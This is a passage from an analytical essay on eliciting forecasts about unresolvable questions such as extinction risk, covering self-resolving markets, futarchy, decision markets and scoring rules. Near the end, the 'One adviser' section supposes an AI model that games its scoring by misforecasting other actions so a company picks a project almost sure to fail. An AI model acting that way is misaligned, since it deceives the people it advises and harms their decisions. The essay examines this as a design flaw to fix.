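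The Forecasting Research Institute then tested whether participants' accuracy on the 38 questions correlated with their views on long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate participants had agreed about extinction, that would have been a reason to listen to them, but so far short-run accuracy does not show which side is better at long-run forecasting.

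This was a weak test, because participants differed little in accuracy and could often score well by expecting nothing to change. A better set of questions might reveal a link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about 2100. But that link would show only what good short-range forecasters believe. Knowing whether those beliefs are justified would also require evidence that their skill lasts over several decades and extends to unprecedented events.

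Reciprocal scoring also depends on a forecasting record, because it guards against lazy and biased answers only if participants trust the reference panel. A record of forecasting elections and oil prices justifies that trust when the question is next month's oil price. On AI, however, the superforecasters' record since 2022 is worse than that of the experts who disagree with them, so the organiser of a new tournament could no longer assume that participants would look to superforecasters for the truth.

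More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, so its answer also depends on an opinion. The superforecasters gave such an affirmation a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

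## The self-resolving market of Srinivasan, Karger and Chen

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen proposed their market in 2023 and published a revised version in 2025. Forecasters report one after another and can see every earlier report, so whoever happens to come last can combine everybody's evidence with his own. The organiser then pays the others using that last report in place of the true outcome. The market therefore relies on somebody having more evidence, rather than on people with good records as reciprocal scoring does.

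### The rules

The organiser publishes an opening probability. Forecasters arrive one at a time and replace the current probability with their own. After each report, the market stops with a small probability α. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee, and the organiser pays everyone before them according to the final report, r. Someone who changed the probability from q₀ to q receives

r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)),

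multiplied by whatever sum the organiser has chosen. The quantity −r ln q − (1 − r) ln(1 − q) is the *cross-entropy* between the final report and hers, which measures how badly q predicts r. She is paid for reducing it.

In the $100 market where Ada raises the forecast from 50% to 70% and Ben lowers it to 60%, suppose dozens of people follow them and the last one reports 80%. Ada receives $16.70 and Ben owes $6.58. If the last report is 40% instead, Ada owes $17.19 and Ben receives $11.09.

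The formula is the same as in a market that pays out its own closing price, but here at least k − 1 people report between any paid forecaster and the person who settles her payment. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, calls the name "self-resolving prediction market" a misnomer because the design is closer to peer prediction carried out in sequence.

People don't know when they report whether at least k more will follow, so even the last person has a reason to take the question seriously. To score about 100 people with k set at 45, the researchers would set α at 1/145. Each report then has a 73% chance of being scored, and there is a 27% chance that the market stops before the 46th report and everyone gets the flat fee regardless of accuracy.

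The payments based on the final report total at most $69 in this example, as in Hanson's market. Forty-five flat fees of $5 would cost another $225. The researchers point out that the size of the fee does not affect the incentives of risk-neutral forecasters, so an organiser could make it much smaller, though people might then be less willing to take part.

### Why a false report might pay

A forecaster can earn more in such a market by misleading the last forecaster. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market stands at 50% and the first of two forecasters has a source that occasionally raises an alarm. She should put the probability at 99% after an alarm and at 49% otherwise. The second forecaster knows almost nothing, so he will more or less repeat her report.

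Suppose there has been no alarm. At $100 stakes, she earns 2 cents by honestly reporting 49%. If she reports 99%, he believes her and also reports about 99%, so she earns about $64. If the market paid out on the actual outcome, the same lie would lose her $166 on average.

The organiser can prevent this by hiding an earlier forecaster's report from the final forecaster, for instance by running two separate markets and scoring each against the other. But the final forecaster then lacks her evidence and starts from the opening price, so she does best to shift her report towards that price, as in other methods that pay for agreement.

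Both problems shrink as the final forecaster has more evidence that an earlier forecaster lacks. Suppose the market opens at 50%, and each person has a piece of evidence, alarming or calming, that is right 70% of the time. The first forecaster's evidence is calming, so she puts the probability at 30%. The table shows the average final report she should expect.

| Later pieces of evidence, including the final forecaster's | If she reports 30% | If she falsely reports 70% | If the final forecaster is in a separate market |
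|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 64% | 47% |
| 10 | 30% | 41% | 35% |
| 45 | 30% | 30.3% | 30.2% |

If a forecaster reports honestly, the final forecaster has all her evidence and more, so her best guess of his report is her own belief, however many people forecast between them. If she lies, later evidence gradually outweighs her false report. In a separate market, later evidence gradually outweighs the opening price.

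In the example with the occasional alarm, nine later pieces of 70% evidence would make the false report less profitable than the honest one.

### How many later forecasters are enough

The researchers' first theorem gives an upper limit on the distortion, meaning the gap between a forecaster's belief and the final report she should expect. The limit depends on how much each piece of evidence reveals. To measure this, they take the chance of each possible signal if the answer is "yes" and its chance if the answer is "no", multiply the two, take the square root, and add up the results. The total, called the Bhattacharyya coefficient, is 1 for useless evidence and 0 for conclusive evidence. For evidence that is right 70% of the time, it is

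√(0.7 × 0.3) + √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.917.

Let B be the largest such coefficient for any forecaster, and let η be the smallest chance that any signal has under either answer. The theorem says that, with k later pieces of evidence, the distortion is at most

¼ × [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] × Bᵏ.

With 70% evidence, η is 0.3 and the coefficient of Bᵏ is 0.476. The distortion stays below 0.01 if 0.476 × 0.917ᵏ < 0.01. This holds when k is greater than ln(47.6)/0.0872 ≈ 44.3, so 45 later forecasters are enough.

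| How often each person's evidence is right | Later forecasters needed to keep the distortion below one percentage point |
|---|---|
| 55% | 461 |
| 60% | 149 |
| 70% | 45 |
| 80% | 21 |
| 90% | 11 |

Greater precision requires few additional forecasters, because each one shrinks the limit by the same proportion. At 70%, reducing the distortion to a tenth of a percentage point takes only 26 more people. The market needs many more forecasters when their evidence is weak, and weak evidence is probably the most that anyone has about the distant future.

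The theorem applies to every market price and every plausible lie, so the number of people it requires is often higher than necessary. For the false report of 70% in the earlier table, 34 later forecasters would keep the distortion below one point.

Honest reporting can also be the best strategy when the distortion is much larger than that, because a false report makes the forecaster less accurate as well as shifting the final report. Another of the researchers' theorems gives the number of later forecasters at which honesty pays strictly more than pretending to have different evidence. For 70% evidence, the theorem gives six, supposedly at any market price.

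Six people are slightly too few when the price is extreme, because one step of the proof holds only if beliefs stay between η and 1 − η, here 30% and 70%. Suppose the market stands at 1% and a forecaster has calming evidence, which lowers her estimate to 0.43%. With six people after her, she expects to earn 21 cents for reporting that estimate honestly and 24 cents for reporting 2.3%, as if her evidence had been alarming. By direct calculation, she needs seven people after her for honesty to earn more at a price of 1%, and twelve at 0.1%.

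Adding a few forecasters easily corrects this error, but the error occurs in the range that matters most for extinction. The researchers remark in an appendix that there is little practical need for forecasts when the starting probability is already very close to 0 or 1. That is true of many questions, but people who put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1% and people who put it at 3% disagree about something important.

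### An equilibrium among honest people

The main theorem says that if all the other forecasters report honestly and believe one another, each forecaster does best to do the same. This makes honesty an equilibrium. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Everyone starts with a common prior and updates correctly on new evidence.
- Different evidence leads to different beliefs, so that later forecasters can work out from each report what the person knew.
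- Once the outcome is fixed, the pieces of evidence are independent of one another.
- No piece of evidence is almost worthless, and none is almost conclusive.

The last condition ensures that new information doesn't run out and that no single forecaster has more influence than the others can outweigh. The researchers believe both parts are plausible in practice.

Honest reporting is one equilibrium, but as in a closing-price market, everyone repeating the opening price of 50% is another. Someone who honestly lowered the forecast to 30% would then lose $8.72. But people who repeat the existing forecast earn nothing from the formula, because they haven't changed the forecast, while an honest forecaster with 70% evidence expects to earn $8.23 if she reports first. In the peer prediction method of Miller and colleagues, by contrast, unanimous answers could pay better than honest ones.

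The first forecaster is an exception. If the market opens at 50% and everyone then reports 90%, she earns about $37 and the others earn nothing. The organiser could prevent this by not basing her pay on the final report, but she would then have no reason to be accurate.

A different reference agent could make dishonesty far more profitable. To pay people sooner, an organiser might score each forecaster against the person k places later. If k is even, successive forecasters could alternate between reporting 0% and 100%. Each would then reverse the previous report and agree perfectly with the reference agent, so all of them would earn an infinite reward. The researchers prefer to use a single final report as the reference partly for this reason, and partly because it limits the organiser's losses.

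The proof also assumes that forecasters get evidence without effort. But people have to look for it, and the reward for finding it falls as the market's estimate nears 0% or 100%. At $100 stakes, a piece of 70% evidence is worth $8.23 when the market stands at 50%, but only 34 cents on average when it stands at 1% or 99%. The later forecasters therefore have the least reason to do research, although the earlier ones depend on them.

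Ordinary markets also reward later research less, but an early trader in them can still rely on the outcome to prove her right. In this market, an early forecaster who expects the others to stop doing research has less reason to do any herself. Srinivasan and colleagues list the effort that research takes as a subject for future work.

### Evidence about a future that is still open

The independence condition is much harder to defend for extinction than for an urn. If 45 people each had independent evidence that was right 70% of the time, their combined forecast would average 99.6% if extinction were coming and 0.4% if it weren't. A few hundred such people would practically know whether humans will be extinct by 2100. But if the answer still depends on future decisions and accidents, nobody could learn it from today's evidence, however many people were asked.

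Present evidence can only show what the world is like now, such as how quickly AI is advancing or how well laboratories contain dangerous viruses. Srinivasan and colleagues do not analyse this case, so what follows extends their argument beyond what they proved.

Suppose the world is in one of two equally likely states. The risk of extinction is 2% in the safer state and 50% in the more dangerous one. The forecasters' evidence is independent given the state, but not given the outcome. With enough evidence, the final forecaster will report nearly 2% or nearly 50%. He never becomes certain whether extinction will happen, but the market doesn't require him to.

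A forecaster whose calming evidence is right 70% of the time gives the dangerous state a probability of 30%. Her forecast of extinction is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 2%, or 16.4%, and she should expect the final report to be the same on average. Honesty is still an equilibrium if enough people come after her. The final report is now a proxy for the best forecast that present evidence allows.

The limit on the distortion becomes tighter. If 45 later forecasters keep the distortion in the probability of the dangerous state below one percentage point, the distortion in the forecast of extinction stays below 0.48 points. But the first forecaster earns less from research, because evidence about the state is worth an average of $2.44 to them, compared with $6.37 for equally reliable evidence about the outcome at the same opening price of 26%.

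This argument depends on having only two states, because then others can work out from a forecaster's probability of extinction exactly how likely she thinks the dangerous one is. The real world has many relevant features, and a rise from 10% to 15% could mean she has learned that AI is advancing faster, that it is harder to control, or that governments are less willing to regulate it. Without her reasons, people who see the number can't tell which, so they can't fully combine her evidence with theirs, and she can no longer assume that her own belief is the best guess of the final report.

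The argument also assumes that people agree about how dangerous each state is. The superforecasters and AI experts from the 2022 tournament disagreed about this even after assuming that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Suppose half the forecasters put the risk at 1%, the other half put it at 6%, and no available evidence would change their minds. If the final forecaster is equally likely to come from either camp and reports honestly, everyone should expect an average final report of 3.5% and does best to report that. If nine in ten participants put the risk at 1%, the best report is 1.5%. The organiser's choice of participants would then determine the forecast, much as the choice of panel does in reciprocal scoring.

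Shared sources cause a further problem. Suppose ten people have all read the same report, which is right 70% of the time, and each treats earlier forecasts as independent evidence. Starting from 50%, the first says 70%, the second 84%, the third 93% and the tenth 99.98%. If the first reader expects the others to count the report repeatedly, she can profit by reporting far more than 70%.

If the ten forecasters realise that they have all read the same source, they will stop at 70%, but nine of them add no information. In the first theorem, a market with 45 later forecasters who rely on only five independent sources has k = 5, which allows a distortion of up to 31 percentage points. Most specialists on extinction know one another's work, so the number of forecasters is a poor guide to the amount of independent evidence.

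### McCluskey's assessment

Peter McCluskey, who had called closing-price markets fatally open to manipulation, thought this design was an important improvement. If M of a market's N traders are manipulators, the chance that one of them determines the payments is M/N. An organiser who attracts many honest traders can therefore make manipulation fairly expensive, though McCluskey remained moderately concerned about it.

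Suppose honest forecasters would finish at 30%, and one report in twenty comes from a manipulator who always reports 90%. The expected final report is 33%, and the best report for everyone else rises by three points. A manipulator with enough money to hold a closing price at 90% can do far more damage. The organiser must still stop him from submitting more reports under other names. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging the reports of several reference agents, which makes the payments less erratic but doesn't change the three-point shift.

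McCluskey also questioned the assumption that honest traders will be available. He found it reasonable if there is some chance, possibly very small, that the truth will settle the market, but less reasonable if everyone knows that it never will. Without that chance, a trader who ignores the evidence risks losing money only to people who have kept to the convention of honesty.

He expected the design to be most useful for questions on which evidence keeps accumulating but never becomes conclusive. His example is a market in the spring of 2020 on whether a social media site should suppress claims that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory. A random trader in 2024 would probably have given a wiser answer than one in 2020, so he would have liked the 2020 traders to have a reason to predict the later answer. He thought such a market would be pointless if nobody will ever know more about the question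 than people know now, as with how many angels can fit on the head of a pin.

The laboratory example shows that other people may already have the later information, in which case the market can finish in a week. The information may also emerge only over several years, and the market then has to stay open for that long. A quick market on extinction can use only today's evidence. Keeping it open for years would allow it to use better evidence, but only survivors would be paid.

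McCluskey applied the idea to the question of whether AI will destroy humanity. He thought it more likely than not that traders would gradually collect weak evidence, such as how far the leading AI is ahead of its competitors, and that their forecasts would improve before AI became powerful enough to kill everyone. He admitted that the market would be biased against scenarios in which AI kills people before they learn anything new. But he preferred good incentives for some scenarios to none at all, and concluded that the proposal would probably improve prediction markets modestly.

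### Untested, with successors

Srinivasan and colleagues ended their paper by calling experiments the most important direction for future work. Lehmann's review of more than 25 ways to elicit beliefs without knowing the truth, updated in May 2025, reports no experiments on this design. The experiments it describes under self-resolving markets tested versions that pay out a price from the market itself.

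Those experiments are weak evidence even for the simpler markets. In a 2012 experiment with 78 participants, three kinds of self-resolving market did slightly worse than an ordinary one, but on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance. Lehmann also reports that few participants in Ahlstrom-Vij's later urn experiment passed a test of whether they understood the rules. They may have behaved the same way in both kinds of market because they didn't notice the difference.

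A proper test of the new design would need many more people for each question. With k at 45 and about 100 scored forecasts per market, 20 markets would require around 2,900 reports. A smaller test is possible because six or seven later forecasters should be enough to make honest reporting the more profitable choice, if the evidence is right 70% of the time and the price isn't extreme. Researchers could draw balls from an urn to make the evidence independent, then show some participants the same draws to see how quickly the market fails.

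Lehmann doubts that theory can replace such tests. He notes that nearly all these methods assume people share a prior and update it on a single piece of evidence. He considers this assumption valid when people only report something they have observed, as in a survey, but not in more complex settings. He also finds that no method fully prevents collusion.

Later work has focused on the reasons behind forecasts. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 paper by Srinivasan and others asks people only for their rationales, because forecasts alone can't show which information people share and which is new. Asking for rationales is the right way to handle the case of the ten people who had all read the same report.

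Chen also helped design evidence markets, in which traders can submit forecasts, evidence or both. The market can close once it has collected a set number of pieces of evidence, each supporting or refuting each possible answer. The organiser then draws the official answer at random, with better-supported answers more likely to win. Hossain and colleagues present this as an alternative to settling on "self-referential beliefs". They also prove a stronger result about honesty, that a trader can gain only a negligible amount by misreporting her belief or withholding evidence, whatever the other traders do.

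The proof assumes that nobody submits false evidence, so someone has to check the evidence. Hossain and colleagues use a language model for this and let traders stake money to dispute its verdicts. Their main example is a contest between AI models at some task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and the model that answers more questions correctly is more likely to win.

Extinction has no equivalent of a test question. Two hundred arguments that AI is dangerous and a hundred that it isn't wouldn't make the risk two in three, since one good argument can outweigh many bad ones. How closely the official answer follows the evidence also depends on a number called the temperature, which the organiser chooses. If 60% of the evidence supports "yes" and 40% supports "no", the market has a 55% chance of settling on "yes" at a temperature of 1, and an 88% chance at a temperature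 of 0.1. Traders would be forecasting the result of this random draw, and its odds would depend partly on the organiser's choice of temperature rather than on anything traders had learned about extinction.

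## Conditional markets and the decision that was not taken

In 1999 Robin Hanson suggested that a decision-maker, such as a city council choosing between a bridge and a tunnel, could open a conditional market for each option and use the prices to decide. Traders would get their stakes back on the option the council rejected.

Hanson later proposed governing whole countries this way and called the idea *futarchy*. As *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* explains, people would still decide democratically on a goal, such as raising a measure of national welfare. Betting markets would then identify the policies most likely to achieve it.

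### Refunds and the wrong project

Suppose that success means a shorter average commute, and the council will build whichever project has the higher closing price. Current prices imply a 60% chance of success for the bridge and 20% for the tunnel. The last trader knows that the true chances are 62% for the bridge and 60% for the tunnel. She trades under Hanson's market scoring rule at the usual $100 stakes, but only her trades on the project that gets built will count.

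If she corrects both prices, the council builds the bridge. The refund cancels her correction of the tunnel's price, although that was by far the more useful of the two. She expects to earn

$100 × [0.62 ln(0.62/0.60) + 0.38 ln(0.38/0.40)] = $0.08.

If she leaves the bridge at 60% and raises the tunnel to 61%, the council builds the tunnel, and she expects

$100 × [0.60 ln(0.61/0.20) + 0.40 ln(0.39/0.80)] = $38.17.

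She therefore gets the worse project built, although her reports are almost accurate.

The council loses only two percentage points here, but it could lose far more. Suppose the tunnel's true chance of success is 5%. The trader can lower the tunnel's price to 5% and claim that the bridge has a 1% chance. The council then builds the tunnel, and she expects to earn $9.39 for predicting its likely failure. She loses nothing by lying about the bridge, because trades in that market are refunded. She earns most by steering the council towards the project whose price is most wrong, however bad the project is.

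Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out this flaw in 2010. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example about a company choosing between solar and wind energy. An expert knows the market is too optimistic about solar, but she can profit from that knowledge only if the company invests in solar. She therefore claims that wind has no chance of making a profit.

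Both examples assume that the manipulator trades last. If another informed trader came after her in the first example, he could raise the market's estimate for the bridge to 62%, and the council would build it. But he would earn only 8 cents, while she has $38 at stake and would outbid him if she had time.

### Giving every action a chance

Chen and colleagues show that the council can restore honest incentives if it gives every option some chance of being chosen, whatever the final prices are, and divides each payment by the chance it gave the chosen option. Traders then expect the same payment as if the council could build both projects and observe both results. The same reasoning applies when an organiser checks one question in ten and pays ten times as much.

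In the example, the council might build the project with the higher price 99% of the time and the other project 1% of the time. The trader now expects $38.27 for correcting both prices and $38.17 for the lie. The difference is small, but she no longer needs to get the tunnel built to earn money from what she knows about it. Choosing at random without adjusting the payments would not be enough, because she would expect 47 cents for honesty and almost $38 for the lie.

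Such a market needs the lottery whatever payment formula it uses. If an option has no chance of being chosen, two traders who disagree only about that option expect the same payment for any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, and it can't be honest for both. Chen and colleagues compare the council to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they know will never be marked. To make them prepare evenly, the assistant has to give every question some chance of being marked and give more weight to the questions less likely to be marked.

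The guarantee covers each trade on its own. As in ordinary markets, someone who can trade twice may gain by misleading others first and correcting them later. The guarantee also assumes that traders don't care which project the council builds. A tunnelling company with a million dollars of profit at stake would willingly lose $38 to sway the decision. Craig Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with such experts by adding payments that compensate them for decisions they dislike, but the organiser has to know how much they stand to lose.

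### The price of a rare draw

A 1% chance of selection multiplies payments by 100. If the lottery selects the tunnel, the honest trader receives $10,986 if it succeeds and owes $6,931 if it fails. If the market opened at 50%, the organiser's maximum loss on the tunnel also rises from $69 to $6,931. The average payments haven't changed, but each side needs enough money to cover the rare large one. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that moves the organiser's risk to a third party. The insurer would have to be indifferent to risk, and traders would still have to cover their own losses.

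The lottery also requires the council to carry out a project it thinks is worse. This may be tolerable when choosing between two routes across a river, but not when one option is dangerous. Suppose a government wants to know what would happen if it released a modified virus, and suspects that the virus would kill ten million people. A 1% chance of releasing it means 100,000 expected deaths. Reducing the chance to one in a million cuts the expected deaths to ten, but multiplies the payments by a million. If the virus might kill everyone, even larger payments don't work, because nobody would be alive to collect them if it did.

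Hardly anyone would believe a government that promised to act on the result of such a draw, and many people would rightly try to stop it. Chen and colleagues call the commitment "possibly noncredible". Bluffing would not work either. If traders think that the council will ignore the lottery whenever it picks the less popular project, they earn nothing by honestly correcting that project's price, and they again have a reason to lie. In the bridge example, the trader prefers honesty to the lie only if she is more than 99.7% sure that the council would build the tunnel after drawing it.

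Uncertainty about other people's reports can sometimes replace the lottery. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), people report simultaneously, so each of them thinks any decision is still possible, and the organiser can follow a fixed rule. This might work for loans to people whose neighbours disagree about them. It can't work for options that everybody expects to be rejected, which include most of the truly dangerous ones.

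### Deaths under a mask mandate

Even if nobody manipulates the prices, they may not measure what the council wants to know. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* takes an example from Karger and colleagues' paper on reciprocal scoring. A government wants to know whether a mask mandate would save lives, so it opens one market on deaths if there is a mandate and another on deaths if there isn't. Governments are more likely to impose mandates when a pandemic is severe, so traders should expect more deaths with a mandate even if masks work.

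Suppose a pandemic is equally likely to be severe, with 500,000 deaths, or mild, with 100,000, and a mandate would prevent a tenth of the deaths in either case. The government has an 80% chance of imposing the mandate if the pandemic is severe and a 20% chance if it is mild. Expected deaths are therefore 378,000 with a mandate (0.8 × 450,000 + 0.2 × 90,000) and 180,000 without one (0.2 × 500,000 + 0.8 × 100,000). Both forecasts are correct, but a minister who compared them would conclude that the mandate causes 198,000 deaths, when it prevents 30,000 on average.

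This is the difference between correlation and causation. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight compares it to the finding that people with high vitamin D are less likely to die. That is largely because they are also richer, thinner and healthier, which is why researchers run randomised trials.

Hanson's comparison of shelter and hotel tickets has the same weakness. If a government would start a geo-engineering programme only after alarming news about the climate, shelter tickets valid only if the programme starts could cost more even if the programme made everyone safer. In their COVID-19 tournament, Karger and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by specifying that each policy began immediately. They could do this only because nobody had to carry the policies out.

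### Two coins

Bloggers have made this objection to futarchy since at least 2015, when *Prediction Markets are Confounded* illustrated it with an American presidential election. The debate became much livelier in 2025, after Dynomight proposed a thought experiment with two coins and Bolton Bailey ran it as a real market.

Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads; otherwise it always lands tails. Shares in each coin pay $1 for heads. When trading closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other. Someone who wants heads should choose A. But 24 hours before the close, the organiser reveals which kind of coin B is. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse and holders of its shares will get refunds. If it always lands heads, they will collect $1. Before the announcement, a share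 in B is therefore worth nearly $1, and Bailey's traders priced it far above A.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepted the result but thought the problem easy to avoid. He had been discussing it since 1999 as "decision selection bias". In his account, it arises when traders set a price, new information then appears, and someone uses that information to decide. After the announcement in Bailey's market, no more information was due and the prices were right.

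Dynomight's second version is harder to dismiss. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser settles the markets immediately, and an equal chance that he reveals what coin B is. Immediate settlement and an announcement are equally likely to come first. If settlement comes first, the organiser flips B as long as its price is higher, and it lands heads 59% of the time. If the announcement comes first, owners of B collect $1 with a probability of 59% and otherwise get refunds. The fair price is therefore

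(0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.59) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 0.74.

B costs 74 cents right up to the moment of decision, so an organiser who settles before the announcement flips the worse coin.

Hanson proposes a separate decision at each possible time, with the options to flip A, flip B or wait. A share in "flip B today" can't benefit from tomorrow's announcement, so it should cost 59 cents. Someone who could wait for the announcement would get heads about 84% of the time (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60), and the market on waiting should reflect that. This works well for an organiser who controls the timing, but it helps less when a crisis or a court can force a decision at any moment.

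### Information that traders lack

In another post, *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson considers a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. The directors know exactly what the shares would be worth in each case, while traders know only the range of possibilities. Prices can then favour keeping the chief executive even though the traders' information favours dismissal. Hanson designed the example as a worst case and shows that such reversals are rare under other assumptions about how the two share values are related.

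Hanson's main remedies are to let the market decide directly, or to let people with inside information trade. In the pandemic example, suppose health officials trade on hospital data showing that the pandemic is severe. The prices move to 450,000 deaths with a mandate and 500,000 without one, and the comparison is now correct. He also recommends announcing when the decision will be made, measuring prices over a short period, and paying more for information just before that period begins.

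*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that these remedies fail because traders can create the bias themselves. Suppose someone proposes spending half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. Traders may come to believe that the market will approve such extravagance only when the economy is strong. Acting on that belief, those with good news about the economy buy shares that pay out if the market approves the bull. Their buying raises the price and makes approval more likely when the economy is strong, which makes the belief true.

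For example, suppose the economy is equally likely to grow by 3% or by 1%, and the bull would reduce growth by 0.1 points. If traders expect the market to approve the bull in 80% of good times and 20% of bad ones, they should forecast growth of 2.5% with it and 1.4% without it. The market therefore approves the bull, although everybody knows it is a waste of money.

This example still depends on information arriving between the price and the decision. If traders had already revealed everything they knew about the economy, both prices would reflect the same estimate of it and differ only by the 0.1 points that the bull subtracts. The post's reply is, in effect, that such full agreement is rare and that a market is most useful when people know different things. That seems right as an objection to early prices, but it is less clear that traders would still have much private information at the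 close if Hanson's rules worked. He has said he hopes to test this in laboratory experiments.

The post's evidence from practice is weak. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether possible car features would interest customers, conditional on the company testing them. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz found that traders were far too optimistic about features that traded at low and middling prices. The post suggests that traders assumed management would test only promising ideas. But if traders had judged that selection correctly, their prices would have been right on average for the features that Ford tested. The excess optimism therefore looks like an ordinary mistake. It may also come from including features that Ford never showed to customers, a problem that Cowgill and Zitzewitz mention.

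Some cryptocurrency projects already use futarchy, typically by comparing the price of their token if a proposal passes with its price if it fails. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposer could raise the first price above the second without creating matching value for the token's owners. It concludes that such a system needs human reviewers, at least for now.

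### Five per cent at random

Randomised decisions do not depend on the circumstances that usually lead to a policy. Because adopting bad policies at random would be harmful, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the proposals a futarchy would otherwise accept. He says this should give good estimates of what happens without a proposal, though estimates of what happens with it might still be biased.

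One of his readers reasonably asked whether the market would have to be conditional on the random rejections alone. If the system would normally accept half of all proposals, random rejections make up only 2.5 of every 52.5 rejections, so a price conditional on all rejections still mostly reflects the usual reasons for rejecting a proposal.

The pandemic example shows how much depends on which decisions count.

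| How the markets settle | Deaths with a mandate | Deaths without one | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| On whatever the government does | 378,000 | 180,000 | 198,000 more |
| The same, but a coin flip makes 5% of the decisions | 372,600 | 186,000 | 186,600 more |
| Only on decisions made by coin flip | 270,000 | 300,000 | 30,000 fewer |

Settling bets only when a coin flip decides gives the right answer, but it makes the market easier to manipulate. In an example from *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, two companies compete for a government contract. Officials choose by coin flip 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, they refund all bets and give the contract to the company with the higher price in about 80% of cases. A company's bets on itself count only if it wins a coin flip, which happens 0.5% of the time. It could therefore risk about $158 million to raise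 its own price for a $1 million contract and still expect a profit. An honest trader who bet against it would be paid just as rarely.

The rule of Chen and colleagues can, in principle, reveal the effects of policies and also let officials act on them, so the post's conclusion that no payout structure can do both is too strong. If payments were 200 times larger, to match the 0.5% chance, the company would expect to lose whatever it risked, and it could afford to risk only about $792,000. Traders would have to guarantee much larger sums, but they could buy collateral that pays out only if the coin flip goes the right way. A claim to $1 with a 0.5% chance of being paid should cost about half a cent.

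Dividing payments by the chance of a mandate can also correct the mandate forecast, without restricting the market to coin flips. Suppose the government commits to deciding by lottery, with the same chances of a mandate as in the example, 80% if the pandemic is severe and 20% if it is mild. If the organiser divides each payment on the mandate by the chance that applied, severe and mild pandemics count equally, and the best forecast is 270,000. This works only if the lottery makes the decision, because a minister who overrides it based on something only he knows brings the bias back.

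### One adviser

A lone adviser can distort a decision even more easily than a trader can. Suppose a company trains an AI model to forecast the result of each available action, takes the action with the best forecast, and scores the model only on that forecast. Under the logarithmic rule at $100 stakes, an honest forecast for the bridge, with its 62% chance of success, has an expected score of −$66. An honest forecast for a project with a 1% chance has an expected score of −$6, because its failure is easy to predict. The model can therefore get a better score by forecasting a chance below 1% for every other action, so that the company picks the project that will almost certainly fail.

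Chen and colleagues solve this by asking the adviser to recommend one action and forecast its chance of success, q. When the only possible results are success and failure, a suitable formula pays her $100 × (2q − q²) if the action succeeds and charges her $100 × q² if it fails. If the true chance is p, she does best to report p, which gives her an expected payment of $100 × p². She therefore wants to recommend the action that is most likely to succeed. In the first example, she expects $38.44 for recommending the bridge and $36.00 for the tunnel. The company can always follow her advice, so it doesn't need a lottery.

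This works because the adviser has a share in the project's success. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have since studied *decision scoring rules* for advisers who both recommend an action and predict its result. Such rules can't elicit much more than the expected benefit. Suppose a company also rewarded its adviser for predicting whether a successful product would take off in spring or autumn. She would then prefer a product whose season was easy to predict, even if it was slightly less likely to succeed, so the company would have to choose between a detailed forecast and the best recommendation.

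The method also handles only one adviser. Chen and colleagues leave open how several experts could combine their knowledge and share the credit, which is the main purpose of markets.

It has one advantage for questions about extinction, though. Suppose that success means human survival and that nobody can pay or collect after a failure. The adviser then does best to report q = 1 for whatever she recommends, so her forecast is worthless. But her expected payment is $100 × p, so she still does best to recommend the action with the highest chance of survival. Payment can therefore encourage a good recommendation even when it can't encourage an honest forecast. The incentive would be small, however. If two policies differ by 0.1 percentage points in the chance of survival, a $1,000 bonus raises her expected payment by only $1 for recommending the safer one, which would matter far less to her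 than her own wish to stay alive.

### Two predictors in competition

In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Rubi Hudson proposes a way to get honest forecasts from AI systems without a lottery. Two predictors forecast the result of every available action, and each receives its own score minus the other's, which makes their rewards add up to zero. An action with a predictable result raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains by steering the user towards it.

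The user also needs a rule for choosing when the predictors disagree. Hudson's "optimistic-max" rule takes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action, then picks the action whose forecast is best. Suppose both predictors know that the bridge has a 62% chance of success and the tunnel 60%. If both are honest, the user builds the bridge and each predictor expects to earn nothing. The table shows what one predictor can expect to earn, at $100 stakes, if its forecasts differ from the other's.

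| What the other predictor does | What this one does | What the user builds | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | Raises the tunnel to 63% | Tunnel | −$0.19 |
| Reports honestly | Lowers the bridge to 55% | Bridge | −$1.00 |
| Puts the bridge at 30% | Reports honestly | Bridge | $21.79 |
| Puts the tunnel at 70% | Reports honestly | Tunnel | $2.26 |

An honest predictor never expects to lose, because no other forecast has a better expected score, whichever action the user takes. If both predictors lie about the bridge to get the tunnel built, either can gain by telling the truth, because under the optimistic rule the user builds the bridge if either forecast for it is high. If both exaggerate the tunnel's prospects, either can win by being honest, because the other's forecast still gets the tunnel built. In equilibrium, the user takes the best action and gets an honest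 forecast for it. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum competition makes this possible.

Forecasts for rejected actions can still be wrong. If both predictors wrongly give the tunnel a 30% chance, the user builds the bridge and neither predictor is penalized. Hudson notes that occasionally choosing an action at random would give the predictors a reason to be honest about actions the user would otherwise reject.

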